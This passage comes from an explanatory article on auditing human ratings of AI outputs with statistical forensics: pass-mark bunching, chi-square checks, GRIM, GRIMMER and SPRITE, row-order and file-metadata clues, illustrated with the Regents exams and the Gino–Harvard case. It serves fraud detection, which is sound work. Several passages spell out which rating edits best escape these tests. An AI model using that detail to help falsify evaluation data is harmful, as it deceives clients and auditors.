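The 0.4% figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and by 2013 manipulation had apparently disappeared everywhere. This is stronger evidence of manipulation than the shape of the distribution alone, because the excess of scores just above the pass mark shrank when schools lost the opportunity to create it. Dee and colleagues caution that they never observed central grading without the ban on re-scoring, so they cannot say whether central grading alone would have been enough.

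Their findings suggest that an auditor who looks only where money is at stake could miss manipulation. Teachers lifted 41.3% of near misses in schools that took part in an experiment linking pay to results, and 44.2% in the comparison schools. Manipulation was also common before the city and federal governments began holding schools to account for their scores. The researchers suggest that many teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing. Manipulation also depended on who was grading. A school's past rate of manipulation strongly predicted its later rate in subjects where the same teachers stayed, but hardly predicted it where all the teachers had left. An auditor of ratings might similarly compare batches by reviewer or coordinator, if the records identify them.

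The method could not identify which students had their scores raised. Likewise, in the batch example, an auditor might estimate that six of the fourteen passing batches had their averages raised without knowing which six.

The argument carries over fairly directly to AI ratings, because a vendor's reviewers, like the teachers, may judge their own organisation's work and know the pass mark. The main difference is scale, since New York had more than a million scores and a vendor may have only dozens of batches. The evidence that these tests work comes from exams, votes and elections. We have not checked whether anyone has run them on AI ratings or benchmark scores, so examples may exist.

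### How a pile can form without anyone changing a score

*Optional stopping* means deciding when to stop collecting data by looking at the result. Suppose a vendor's true average is 3.95. A fixed batch of 200 ratings reaches 4.0 about a quarter of the time. If the vendor can keep adding ratings one at a time, up to a total of 400, and closes the batch as soon as the average reaches 4.0, it will pass about 42% of the time. All of the extra passes land on exactly 4.000, because the highest score, 5, is only one point above the target, so a single rating can raise a failing batch to the target but not past it. The list of averages would then show a sharp spike at 4.000 even though every score was genuine and the vendor had deleted none. Irregular sizes among the batches at 4.000, such as 213 or 268, are evidence of optional stopping. If the contract fixed every batch at 200 in advance and the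 vendor delivered all of them, optional stopping cannot be the cause.

A vendor can also produce a jump by *selective submission*, delivering the batches that pass and keeping back those that fail. Votes in the US House of Representatives from 1857 to 2004 show a similar jump. McCrary found that bills passed by one or two votes 2.6 times as often as they failed by one or two, and the density test gave a jump of 0.521 with a standard error of 0.079. This can happen without anyone miscounting votes, because representatives can trade support and a bill is more likely to reach the floor if its backers expect it to pass.

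If a vendor withholds failing batches, there should be a gap below the pass mark but no matching excess above it, because the missing batches haven't moved to the other side. In New York, the shortfall below each cutoff was about the same size as the excess above it, which suggests that exams had moved rather than disappeared. With only a few dozen batches, the difference can be hard to see. If a vendor's batches average 3.95 and it delivers only those that pass, about two thirds of the delivered batches will fall between 4.00 and 4.045, which looks much like a pile on a chart. The auditor then needs a list of every batch the vendor started. Withholding failed work may be acceptable if the contract allows it, but the delivered averages will still overstate the quality of the vendor's work as a whole.

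Rounding is easier to rule out. If a report gives averages to one decimal place, everything from 3.95 to 4.045 becomes 4.0, and all sixteen batches in the example appear to hit the target exactly. Conversions between scales can have a similar effect. On one Regents biology exam, 1,820 students scored 77, about twice as many as scored 76 or 78, because two raw totals converted to 77 and only one each to 76 and 78. Dee and colleagues corrected for this before fitting their curve. An auditor of ratings should work from unrounded totals and find out how the vendor calculated them.

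Real effort to reach the target is a more serious alternative explanation, since targets exist to encourage it. A team might improve its chatbot until the true average was exactly 4.00 and then stop. But the averages of batches of honest ratings would still scatter around 4.00, with about 26% of them in each of the two windows next to the target. Effort can shift the whole distribution, but it can't by itself remove the batches at 3.98 and leave those at 4.02. To do that, somebody would have to see the running average and act on it before the batch closed, by stopping early or choosing easier prompts for the remaining ratings. Students taking the Regents exams could hardly do the equivalent, because only graders had the charts that converted raw points into final scores.

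### Exact hits, overshooting and clean results

A single batch that averages exactly 4.000 is weak evidence of adjustment. If a vendor's true average is 4.00, about 2.8% of its honest batches of 200 will average exactly 4.000, which is one or two in a year of weekly deliveries. If somebody adjusts 1% of all batches, always to exactly 4.000, only about a quarter of the batches at 4.000 will be adjusted ones. An auditor who would have been just as suspicious of 4.005 or 4.010 should also count the chance of those results, which brings the total for an honest batch to about 8%. The chance that at least one honest batch will look suspicious grows further when an auditor checks many vendors at once.

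A careful tamperer can overshoot the pass mark to avoid hitting it exactly. If four of the fourteen passing batches in the example had averaged 4.06 or higher, the count would be ten against two, and the coin-toss probability would rise from 0.002 to 0.019. Frandsen's test would weaken more, because it excludes everything above 4.005. But there would still be a gap below the pass mark where the near misses should be.

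Teachers in New York overshot the pass mark because of the scoring system. One extra essay point could turn a 63 into a 67, so Dee and colleagues used the grading rules to set the upper limit of the suspicious range in English and social studies at 67 to 69, depending on the exam. An auditor of ratings usually has no such rule for estimating how far past the mark a manager would go, and choosing a range after seeing the data makes the result less trustworthy.

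Other kinds of tampering leave no cluster. If a manager adds 0.1 to every batch's average, the whole distribution shifts but stays smooth. Dee and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the additional manipulation around each cutoff and could not separate a smooth bias in grading from real differences in ability. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. In an example from McCrary, teachers push some students just over a cutoff and an equal number just under it, and the density test detects nothing.

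A non-significant result does not rule out manipulation either. Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 manipulation tests on data from 36 published studies that had relied on cutoffs. For more than 44% of the jumps, the data could not rule out an upward jump of 50%. Fitzgerald recommends testing whether any jump is small enough to ignore, instead of taking a non-significant result as reassurance. That test is hard to pass with only a few batches. Even if the example had produced eight averages in each window, the 95% range from McCrary's formula, with the same bandwidth as before, would include a curve more than eight times as high on the passing side as on the failing side.

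## What moving an average does to the ratings beneath it

An auditor needs dozens of batches to see whether their averages cluster at the pass mark, and a client may have only one. The client can still check the individual ratings in that batch, because anyone who edits ratings to raise the average has to change some of them. Whether those changes are detectable depends on which ratings the person chooses.

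An example batch of 200 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 has ten 1s, fourteen 2s, thirty-six 3s, sixty-four 4s and seventy-six 5s. The scores add up to 782, so the average is 3.91. A target average of 4.00 requires a total of 800, or 18 more points.

### Finding eighteen points

A manager could add 18 points by raising eighteen 3s to 4s or six 2s to 5s. Deleting six 1s also works, because each is three points below the target average of 4. The remaining 194 ratings total 776 and average exactly 4.00. A more careful manager might spread the changes out by raising two 1s, two 2s and two 3s to 5s.

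| Batch | 1s | 2s | 3s | 4s | 5s | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 | 36 | 64 | 76 | 3.91 | 1.28 |
| Eighteen 3s raised to 4 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 82 | 76 | 4.00 | 1.20 |
| Six 2s raised to 5 | 10 | 8 | 36 | 64 | 82 | 4.00 | 1.20 |
| Six 1s deleted | 4 | 14 | 36 | 64 | 76 | 4.00 | 1.05 |
| Two 1s, two 2s and two 3s raised to 5 | 8 | 12 | 34 | 64 | 82 | 4.00 | 1.18 |

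The variance falls in every case, but too little to be strong evidence of tampering. If this vendor's honest batches had a long-run variance of 1.28, the variance of a single batch of 200 would typically differ from that by about 0.13, so a fall to 1.20 could easily be chance. Deleting the 1s lowers the variance more, to 1.05, because they were the scores furthest from the average, but even that fall is less than twice the typical difference. Honest improvement also tends to reduce the variance when ratings are near the top of the scale, because a 5 can't rise any further.

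If the contract specified 200 ratings, deleting six leaves another trace, because the batch is now short. The vendor could fill the gap by collecting six new ratings. If these averaged 3.91, like the original batch, the total would be about 799.5, so the vendor would have a roughly even chance of passing with a full batch of genuine ratings.

### Testing the counts against a reference

A chi-square test compares the number of ratings at each score with the number an auditor would expect. For each score, the auditor subtracts the expected count from the observed count, squares the difference and divides by the expected count. The test statistic is the sum of the five results. Because the five counts must add up to the size of the batch, only four can vary freely, so the test has four *degrees of freedom*. For honest batches, the statistic averages 4 and exceeds 9.49 about 5% of the time.

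Suppose the auditor knows that the vendor's honest ratings are, in the long run, 5% ones, 7% twos, 18% threes, 32% fours and 38% fives, the same as in the original batch. After the manager changes 18 threes to fours, the batch has 18 threes instead of the expected 36, and 82 fours instead of the expected 64. The chi-squared statistic is 18²/36 + 18²/64 = 14.1, which gives a p-value of about 0.007. This is strong evidence that the batch doesn't follow the reference distribution.

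Raising six 2s to 5s gives a chi-square statistic of only 6²/14 + 6²/76 ≈ 3.0, with a p-value of about 0.55. Deleting six 1s gives 3.5 and a p-value of about 0.47, after the auditor scales the expected counts down to 194 ratings. The spread-out version gives 1.3 and a p-value of about 0.87.

The statistic depends on how many ratings moved from one score to another, not how far they moved, so a few large changes can escape a test that catches many small ones. A 2 that becomes a 5 counts the same as a 2 that becomes a 3, but it brings the manager three times as many points. A large change also carries a risk for the manager, because the rater may have written a comment that fits a 2 but not a 5. Investigators used such mismatches to question ratings in a study of professional networking.

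The p-values above are for a batch that matched the reference exactly before anyone edited it. Real batches would already differ from the reference by chance, which can hide an edit or exaggerate it. With this chance variation included, a test at the 5% level would catch the eighteen small changes about 87% of the time, the six raised 2s about 25% of the time, and the spread-out version about 12% of the time.

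An auditor who tested only whether the average was higher than usual would catch the spread-out version more often, but still only about 30% of the time at the same 5% level. The chi-square test is weaker here because it covers any change in the counts, not just a rise in the average. Even the better test can't distinguish editing from good luck, since an honest batch from this vendor would reach an average of 4.00 about one time in seven. The spread-out version is also close to the least conspicuous edit possible. Any edit that raises the average of these 200 ratings by 0.09 adds at least 1.26 to the chi-square statistic, and the spread-out version adds 1.27.

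### Where a reference could come from

This result depends mostly on the assumption that the auditor knows the honest proportions. An auditor might have only last week's batch. If that batch also had 200 ratings and happened to contain the original counts, the test would have to allow for chance in both batches. The statistic for the eighteen raised 3s would drop from 14.1 to 8.2, and the p-value would rise to 0.08. Pooling many earlier batches reduces this problem, but if the manager has been raising 3s every week, the reference will contain the same tampering and the new batch will fit it well.

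The prompts and the raters also need to be comparable. A week of harder prompts can produce more 1s and 2s without any dishonesty, and a change of raters can move scores between 3 and 4 because people use the middle of a scale differently. Even when the raters stay the same, each rater's scores tend to be similar. If this doubles the variance of the counts, a simple correction halves the statistic for the eighteen raised 3s to 7.0, which gives a p-value of about 0.13.

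A better reference would be a random sample of the same outputs, rated again under the same instructions by people who don't work for the vendor. This costs money, and the sample needs to be fairly large for the reason just given. The raw record of the batch is better still, but an auditor who has it doesn't need a chi-square test. They can compare the two files row by row, which reveals six changed rows as clearly as eighteen.

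### Averages that whole numbers cannot produce

Sometimes the client receives only an average in a report, without the individual ratings. Brown and Heathers (2017) devised a check for this situation in *The GRIM Test* (granularity-related inconsistency of means). The check works because whole-number ratings must add up to a whole number.

Suppose a report gives an average of 3.45 for 30 whole-number ratings. This average is impossible, because a total of 103 would give 3.43 and a total of 104 would give 3.47. To check any reported average, an auditor takes the range of averages that would round to it and multiplies both ends by the number of ratings. If the resulting range of totals contains no whole number, the average is impossible. In this example, the averages run from 3.445 up to but not including 3.455, so the total would have to be at least 103.35 and less than 103.65.

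GRIM is useful for small samples and precise averages. *The GRIMMER test* (Anaya, 2016) gives a formula for the chance that GRIM rejects an average picked at random. For *N* whole-number ratings and an average reported to *D* decimal places, the chance is 1 − *N*/10ᴰ, or zero once *N* reaches 10ᴰ.

| Ratings | Chance of rejection, two decimals | Chance of rejection, three decimals |
|---|---|---|
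| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 30 | 70% | 97% |
| 50 | 50% | 95% |
| 100 | 0% | 90% |
| 200 | 0% | 80% |

The average of 200 whole numbers always has a 0 or 5 in the third decimal place, so a client that receives batches of 200 should ask for at least three decimals, or for the total. If a manager deleted seven 1s from the example but still reported 200 ratings, the average would be 775/193, or 4.016, which 200 ratings cannot produce.

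But the formula assumes an arbitrary average, and someone who wants to meet a target of 4.00 may well write down 4.00. Any number of ratings can average exactly 4, so GRIM can never reject it. GRIM can't reject any of the altered batches in the example either, because their averages are correct for the altered scores. Anaya acknowledges that these tests miss invented data if someone calculates the summary correctly. They can catch a figure that wasn't calculated from the ratings, but most of the tampering in this example changes the ratings themselves.

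Errors are also common where no one has established dishonesty. Brown and Heathers looked at 260 recent psychology articles and could test 71. Of those, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible average, and 16 contained several. If honest vendors make reporting errors about as often as the psychologists did, an auditor who treats every impossible average as fraud will falsely accuse many of them.

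### Checking the spread and reconstructing the ratings

Anaya extended GRIM to variances and standard deviations and called the result GRIMMER. If 30 whole-number ratings average 3.47, their total must be 104. Squaring a whole number doesn't change whether it is odd or even, so because 104 is even, the sum of the squared ratings must be even too. A sum of 394 gives a standard deviation of 1.07, and 396 gives 1.11. A reported standard deviation of 1.09 would need a sum of 395, which is odd, so it is impossible even though the average passes GRIM.

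Anaya had a computer list the possible variances for each sample size up to 99, rather than starting from this argument. He noticed that their decimal parts repeated in a pattern for every size from five upwards, then checked reported figures against the patterns and the averages that could accompany them. Allard later worked out an analytic version, and the software function *GRIMMER_test* also applies it to scales with several items.

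GRIMMER can still find errors in samples where GRIM has almost no power. With 99 ratings and averages reported to two decimals, GRIM would reject only 1% of random averages. In Anaya's simulations, GRIMMER rejected 51% of the variances paired with averages that had passed GRIM, and 56% of the standard deviations below 1. Its power to detect inconsistent variances fell to roughly zero at 200 ratings. For standard deviations above 2, it was already zero at 51 ratings, although ratings from 1 to 5 seldom spread that widely.

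A reported average and standard deviation may be possible but still reveal something odd about the ratings behind them. SPRITE (sample parameter reconstruction via iterative techniques) searches for datasets that match both figures. It starts with a set of scores that has the right average, then repeatedly moves one score up and another down until the standard deviation also matches. Running it many times gives a sample of the possible datasets. CLOSURE, an algorithm in the *unsum* software package, lists every dataset that fits, but it can take so long that the package's RDocumentation page recommends SPRITE for difficult cases.

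When a sample is small and its average is extreme, only one set of ratings may fit the reported statistics. Suppose a vendor reports 30 ratings from 1 to 5 with an average of 4.80 and a standard deviation of 0.81. The ratings total 144, six points below the maximum, and only twenty-eight 5s, one 3 and one 1 would give both that total and that standard deviation. If the same report claims that no answer scored below 3, something in it is wrong.

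The 200-rating example is much less informative, because 399 different sets of counts have an average of exactly 4 and a variance of exactly 1.20. They include the batch with eighteen raised 3s and the batch with six raised 2s, and the number of 1s ranges from none to twenty. A reconstruction could rule out some claims about the batch, but it could not show that anyone had changed a score or identify which scores were changed. *An Introduction to Forensic Metascience* (Heathers, 2025), a free handbook, covers checks of this kind.

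### How an honest average can look impossible

The arithmetic behind GRIM is certain, but an auditor can easily apply it to the wrong numbers. The impossible average of 3.45 from 30 ratings has at least four innocent explanations:

- One rater skipped the question. The remaining 29 ratings add up to 100 and average 3.45.
- The interface allowed half points. A total of 103.5 gives exactly 3.45.
- Each rating is itself the average of two scores, such as one for accuracy and one for tone. There are then 60 scores, and a total of 207 gives 3.45. With three scores per rating, however, 3.45 would still be impossible.
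- The vendor weighted the ratings. If 20 ratings of English answers average 3.40 and 10 ratings of German answers average 3.50, counting the two languages equally gives 3.45, although the 30 ratings have an ordinary average of 3.43.

*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a commentary that has not been peer reviewed, describes a published dispute over whether some reported averages were possible. Wisman and Shrira had reported that men could detect women's sexual arousal by smell. Sakaluk checked their results with GRIM-style tests and SPRITE, treating each participant's attractiveness score as a single whole-number rating, and several averages appeared impossible. Wisman and Shrira replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of those averages possible. This answered the objection to those averages,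 but it didn't show that the original finding was right.

Rounding causes smaller problems. An average of 3.4 from 16 ratings passes GRIM if the vendor rounded to one decimal, but fails if the figure was 3.40 and a spreadsheet dropped the final zero. Rules for rounding halves also differ. In one trial the commentary discusses, 40 patients in each group answered eight yes-or-no items, and the reported averages included 5.67 and 5.77. The nearest totals give 5.675 and 5.775, which would normally round up to 5.68 and 5.78. The commentary counts both averages as failures but labels them borderline, and Anaya notes that some software rounds halves down. The journal later retracted the trial's article after wider concerns about its data and p-values.

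An auditor can settle most of these questions by asking for the ratings and the calculation. If the vendor supplies both and the corrected average still meets the target, the impossible figure was probably a mistake with no effect on the decision. A refusal leaves the inconsistency unexplained, though the vendor may have contractual or privacy reasons to withhold individual ratings.

### Published human evaluations of AI

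A brief search of one preprint archive found no published use of GRIM, GRIMMER or SPRITE on human evaluations of AI, but the search was too narrow to show that nobody has tried. The closest work it found in computing was *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020), which used a different check called statcheck. It recalculates a p-value from the test statistic and degrees of freedom printed beside it, and flags a mismatch as more serious if the recalculated value would reverse the decision about significance.

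Many AI evaluations would be hard to check with GRIM because their reports leave out the necessary numbers. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined human evaluations of long-form generated text in papers from language-technology conferences between 2023 and 2025. It found that 15% did not report the sample size and 23% did not report the number of annotators. Reported sample sizes ranged from 10 to 23,040, with a median of 170.

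GRIM cannot reject any average of 170 ratings reported to two decimals. With three decimals, it would have an 83% chance of rejecting a random average. If three people rated each of 170 outputs, there would be 510 ratings, and that chance would fall to 49%. An outsider would also need to know whether the researchers averaged all 510 ratings or first combined the three for each output. Statcheck wouldn't help with most of these papers, since only 9% reported any statistical metrics.

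Older evaluations were often smaller. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a survey by van der Lee and colleagues in which the median evaluation covered 100 generated texts. It also cites a review by Amidei and colleagues in which 68 of 85 recent papers treated the steps between scores on a rating scale as equal. Statisticians criticise this because the difference between a 1 and a 2 may not equal the difference between a 4 and a 5, but averaging the scores produces figures that GRIM can check.

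The smallest evaluations may be the most worthwhile to check, partly because GRIM is most powerful for small samples. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found a slight tendency, in rating-scale comparisons from a major 2019 conference, for smaller samples to go with larger reported differences between systems. Researchers sometimes read this pattern as a sign that disappointing results went unpublished, but it isn't evidence that anybody altered a rating.

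### Digits and repeated values

Digit tests are better known than GRIM, but most are useless for a five-point scale. Benford's law describes the first digits of many collections of numbers that span several orders of magnitude, such as town populations. About 30% of such numbers begin with 1 and about 8% begin with 5. A rating on a five-point scale is a single digit, so how often each digit appears depends on how good the outputs were. The original batch of genuine ratings has 5% 1s and 38% 5s, so it would fail a Benford test badly.

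Last-digit tests don't suit ratings from 1 to 5, because raters choose the only digit on purpose. The tests are meant for measurements that are finer than anyone needs. The final digit of such a measurement is close to random, so each value from 0 to 9 should appear about equally often, and people who invent measurements often fail to reproduce this.

Simonsohn (2019), in *Number-Bunching*, developed a test that uses the entire number to check whether exact values repeat too often. It measures repetition by the average frequency, which is the number of times each observation's value appears in the dataset, averaged across all observations. In the dataset 11, 15, 15, the counts are 1, 2 and 2, so the average frequency is 1.67.

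Simonsohn applied this to a study of hand-sanitiser use in Chinese factories, which recorded weights to a hundredth of a gram. He separated the whole grams from the decimals and shuffled the decimals among the observations, which did not change how common each decimal was. He then recalculated the average frequency, and repeated the shuffle and calculation many times to see how much repetition to expect by chance. The repetition in one experiment would occur by chance 23 times in 10,000, and in another less than once in a million. The same decimals were common in both experiments, although they took place three years apart in different factories with different scales.

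The test did not flag two datasets that should have been clean, one of real weights and one simulated. Simonsohn also checked whether rounding could explain the results, but the most common values included unrounded ones such as 53.29. After reading a draft of his analysis, the sanitiser study's first two authors asked for the study to be retracted.

This version of the test doesn't work for five-point ratings, because they repeat constantly (the honest batch has an average frequency of about 57) and have no decimals to shuffle. Simonsohn makes the same point about rating scales in general, and suggests using average frequency on them only to test a specific expectation or to compare groups.

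Sliders from 0 to 100, like the one in PluriHarms, are more promising. An auditor could shuffle the last digits, so that 73 and 48 might become 78 and 43. This would preserve the raters' overall preference for scores ending in 0 or 5, but it wouldn't account for the particular appeal of 50 and 75, or for the pile of honest scores at 100, where the scale ends. Honest slider ratings could easily fail the test as a result. It would be safer to compare the vendor's scores with random samples of the same size from ratings that independent people gave through the same interface.

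With such a reference, an unusual number of scores at 67 or 83 would be more informative than a pile at 80. A coordinator who invents rows might keep returning to a few favourite numbers, and two supposedly independent raters might share them. A manager who added four points to a set of genuine scores would move the natural piles at 50, 60 and 70 to 54, 64 and 74. Simonsohn demonstrated the method on weights, so its use on ratings is an inference. A manager who raised a handful of scores to different, ordinary-looking values would leave almost no bunching for the method to detect.

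## Rows, times and files out of order

A manager who spreads edits across several scores can leave the counts in a batch looking ordinary, but counts don't depend on the order of the rows. An *ordering anomaly* is a row, time or identifier that is out of place given how people should have created or sorted the data. It can lead an auditor to particular rows, and sometimes to their earlier values.

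### Why a sorted file keeps a trace of old values

The example batch of 200 ratings has an average of 3.91 and a target of 4.00. A manager looking for low scores to raise will probably sort the spreadsheet by score, which puts the ten 1s in rows 1 to 10, the fourteen 2s in rows 11 to 24, and the thirty-six 3s in rows 25 to 60. The manager types 5 over the 2s in rows 15 to 20, which raises the average to 4.00, and sends the file to the client.

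Spreadsheet software doesn't normally re-sort rows when somebody changes a value, so the six 5s stay where they are, with 2s above and below them. If the rows were sorted before the edit, each of those 5s must have been a 2, because no other score belongs between two 2s. Changing them back to 2s returns the average to 3.91.

The inference is less exact when the ratings on either side of the out-of-order rows differ. If the manager had raised the first eighteen 3s to 4s, in rows 25 to 42, the new 4s would lie between the last 2 and the first remaining 3. Each could have been a 2 or a 3, so the original average could be anywhere from 3.82 to 3.91. If the manager had raised the last eighteen 3s, in rows 43 to 60, the new 4s would come directly before the original 4s and the file would still be in order.

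### Thirteen rows in a study of creativity

In *Data Falsificada (Part 3)*, a 2023 post on their research blog, Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson applied this reasoning to an experiment published in 2014 by Wiltermuth and Francesca Gino, then a professor at Harvard Business School. Gino denies falsifying data.

The 178 participants did a virtual coin-toss task in which they could cheat for a reward. They then had one minute to list creative uses for a newspaper. The 43 people recorded as cheaters listed an average of 8.3 uses, and the other 135 listed an average of 6.5 (p < 0.0001).

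Somebody had sorted the file by whether the person cheated and then by the number of uses. All 135 non-cheaters were in order, but 13 of the 43 cheaters were not. Row 141, for instance, contained a 13, although the row above had a 4 and the next value in sequence was a 5. If somebody changed that value after sorting, the original must have been a 4 or a 5.

Uri and colleagues worked out the lowest and highest possible original value for each of the 13 rows. The p-value for the difference between the groups rose to 0.292 with the lowest values and 0.180 with the highest. The published result clearly depended on those 13 rows, although neither p-value shows that cheaters and non-cheaters were equally creative. Even with the highest values, the cheaters' average fell from 8.3 to 6.95, which works out to a reduction of about 4.5 uses for each changed row.

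Cutting 13 high scores will shrink almost any gap between two averages. The researchers therefore compared the whole distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest distance between two cumulative curves. After they restored the highest possible values, the test gave a p-value of 0.456, so the two groups looked much alike across the full range of scores as well as on average.

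They then applied the same 13 reductions to 13 randomly chosen cheaters, and repeated this one million times. The cheaters' average was 6.95 every time, but hardly any of the random choices made the distributions as similar as the original 13 rows had. This is good evidence that the positions of those rows reveal something about their old values. The million trials may make it sound somewhat stronger than it is, because a random choice can subtract eight uses from somebody who listed only six, which is bound to look odd. The researchers also tried a version in which no value could fall below 1, with essentially the same result, but that version creates an artificial cluster of 1s.

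A forensic firm hired by Harvard later compared the published data with an earlier version of the file. Uri and colleagues summarised its findings in *Exhibits 3, 4, and 5* (2023), named after documents in a lawsuit Gino had brought. The exhibit didn't cover the number of newspaper uses, so the 13 inferred values remain unconfirmed. It did report that some participants' records of whether they had claimed a correct coin-toss guess had changed from 0 to 1, and that the same cells were highlighted in grey in the earlier file. Cheaters also did significantly better on a second creativity test in the published data, but not in the earlier version. Since the records used to identify cheaters had changed too, restoring the 13 values would not recover the original dataset.

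### Moved rows in the signing study

The order of rows can also show that somebody moved a genuine result from one group to another. In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023), Uri, Joe and Leif analysed an experiment from a 2012 paper by Gino and four co-authors. Its 101 participants reported how many puzzles they had solved and claimed expenses on a tax form. Some signed an honesty statement at the top of the form, some at the bottom, and a control group did not sign. According to the paper, 37% of those who signed at the top exaggerated their puzzle results, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom.

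The posted spreadsheet was sorted by group and then by participant number, with a few exceptions. Participant 49 appeared twice with identical personal details, and six neighbouring rows, three in each signing group, had numbers out of sequence. These eight rows were among the most extreme in their groups, and all of them supported the paper's hypothesis.

The spreadsheet also contained formulas, which allowed another check. An Excel .xlsx file is a zip archive of smaller files. One of them, *calcChain.xml*, lists the cells that contain formulas in the order Excel calculates them, which can preserve the order in which someone first entered them. In the researchers' demonstration, a multiplication table has one formula in each row, and someone moves row 7 to row 12. The formula is now in cell C12, but *calcChain.xml* still lists it between C6 and C8.

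Uri and colleagues looked up the out-of-sequence rows the same way. The table shows where five of the six appear to have come from.

| Participant | Group in the posted file | Neighbours in calcChain | Neighbours' group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Signed at the bottom | 3 and 10 | Control |
| 12 | Signed at the top | 8 and 13 | Signed at the bottom |
| 51 and 52 | One in each signing group | 50 and 53 | Control |
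| 91 | Signed at the bottom | 90 and 92 | Signed at the bottom |

The first four had apparently changed groups, and each number fits between its old neighbours. Participant 91 had moved within the same group, which could not have affected the result. The researchers suggest that this was a mistake or an incidental move, or that they themselves had misunderstood part of calcChain. The sixth row was harder to trace, but it may have changed places with a row in the control group.

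An earlier copy of the data was available to check this inference. The forensic firm compared the published data with a file from the research assistant who had helped run the study, and matched 90 of the 101 rows on both participant number and group. Uri and colleagues had flagged eight participant numbers as suspicious, and all eight were among the 11 rows that did not match. They put the probability of this happening by chance at about one in a billion. They had also noticed that number 13 appeared twice, but had not flagged it because the two people had different ages and degree subjects. The assistant's file contained both people, so that duplicate was probably an innocent data entry mistake.

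The same comparison showed how much the check of row order had missed. The firm reported that 52% of responses contained entries modified without apparent cause, whereas Uri and colleagues had flagged only nine rows. An auditor who finds a few misplaced rows should not assume that the rest of the file is sound.

Deleting the suspicious rows doesn't repair the damage either. Uri and colleagues compare it to rolling a die, changing every six to a one and then throwing out the changed rolls. The average is still too low because the sixes are missing. In the batch of 200, an auditor who deleted the six false 5s would get an average of 3.97, still above the original 3.91, because six genuine 2s would still be missing.

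CalcChain is useful only in certain files. It covers only formulas and contains no times, according to the documentation for tidychain, a software package that reads it. Somebody can also remove the history by pasting the values into a new file, and programs other than Excel may never write a calcChain. A plain table of scores exported from a rating platform will usually have no formulas. An auditor is more likely to find formulas in a coordinator's working spreadsheet, perhaps in a column that averages each output's scores for accuracy and tone. There, calcChain might show that somebody had moved poorly rated outputs from the new model's group to the old model's.

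Ordinary editing also disturbs the calculation order. In an example from the tidychain documentation, the software flags 2,847 of 6,142 formula cells (46.4%) as late additions in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology financial model created in 2000 and last modified in 2023. The documentation attributes them to years of normal maintenance. A few misplaced rows in an otherwise orderly file are more informative than thousands in an old working document.

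### The disputed file in Gino v. Harvard

File dates became important in the litigation over the signing study. In October 2023, Gino wrote on her website that Harvard had investigated the wrong dataset and that she had found the correct one, which matched the published results. Harvard alleges that she fabricated this file. *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) describes a report on the file by Julian Ackert, a forensic expert whom Harvard hired.

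An Excel file on a Mac has two last-modified dates, one that Excel stores inside the file and one in the operating system's catalogue. According to Simonsohn, saving the file updates both dates, while copying it updates only the operating system's. The operating system's date can therefore be later than Excel's but shouldn't be earlier. For the disputed file, Excel's date was 23 September 2023 and the operating system's was 17 July 2010. Ackert concluded that somebody had manually backdated the file.

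He also used evidence other than the dates. Harvard had copied Gino's work laptop in 2021 and again in 2024, and only the later copy contained the disputed file. The 2021 copy had a file with the same name in the same folder, but with different contents. According to the laptop's activity log, somebody connected a USB drive on 23 September 2023 and, 18 seconds later, copied the disputed file from it over the existing one.

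In a sworn statement, Gino denied that she or anyone acting for her had created a backdated file or overwritten data to destroy evidence. She said the file was genuine and that she had found it in the summer of 2023 among materials stored in her former office. The 2023 date inside the file fits her account, because Simonsohn acknowledges that opening and saving an old file would update that date. The 2010 date and the earlier copy of the laptop are harder to reconcile with her account. Both accounts come from interested parties, because Gino had sued Simonsohn, and Harvard, her opponent in court, was paying Ackert.

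One odd date is weak evidence. A file's internal date may be three days after the batch closed just because someone opened the file and saved it. The evidence is stronger when several independent records conflict with the vendor's account, especially if one is a copy the vendor could not have changed.

### What Harvard and the court decided

Data Colada took its concerns about four studies to Harvard Business School in 2021. Isaac reported in the *Harvard Crimson* that a faculty committee had found Gino responsible for research misconduct and recommended her dismissal. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025. In *Harvard’s Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*, Simmons (2024) could compare the posted data for one of the studies, on professional networking, with the original survey file.

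Gino has suggested that errors in handling the data or malice by colleagues could account for the problems, according to the Russian magazine Афиша Daily, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*. Her lawyers disputed that one retracted paper's published data differed from the originals, arguing that there was "no original data available", according to the retraction notice, as reported by Fortune (2023). In a statement quoted by Poets&Quants (2025), she called Harvard's conclusion "clearly wrong" and said the university had stopped her from defending herself publicly.

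Francesca Gino sued Harvard and the three bloggers in 2023. In September 2024 the court dismissed her original defamation claims against them, according to Poets&Quants, and she later dropped the bloggers from the case. Harvard then filed its own defamation claim, alleging that she had submitted falsified evidence (Byrne, 2025, *Claiming Francesca Gino Falsified Evidence, Harvard Sues Her For Defamation*).

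On 2 November 2026, the judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of Gino's claims, cancelling a trial due to begin on 7 December. Chavez (2026), in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*, notes that the ruling did not decide whether Gino had committed misconduct. Later that month, she asked the judge to reconsider her breach-of-contract claim. Harvard's defamation claim and its request for sanctions over evidence it says she destroyed were still pending at the end of November, according to Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026), in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*. Gino told them that Harvard's finding on the networking study relied on a timeline of computer files that both sides' experts had disputed.

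### Applying the same checks to a rating log

A good rating platform records when a rater saw an output, when they saved a score and when anyone changed it, so it allows more checks than a spreadsheet does. The table applies the reasoning about research files to these logs, an extension that rests on argument.

| Trace | Tampering that could cause it | Ordinary causes | Record to check |
|---|---|---|---|
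| Identifiers skip | Somebody deleted ratings | Raters skipped tasks, or a save failed | The list of every task issued |
| Identifiers repeat | Somebody copied rows | A rater clicked twice, or a slow connection sent the rating again | Save times of both copies |
| Edits after the batch closed | Somebody saw the average and changed it | Planned review or a late dispute | The reason for each edit |
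| A score saved before the output appeared | Somebody imported invented ratings | Two computers' clocks disagreed | Other ratings from the same device |
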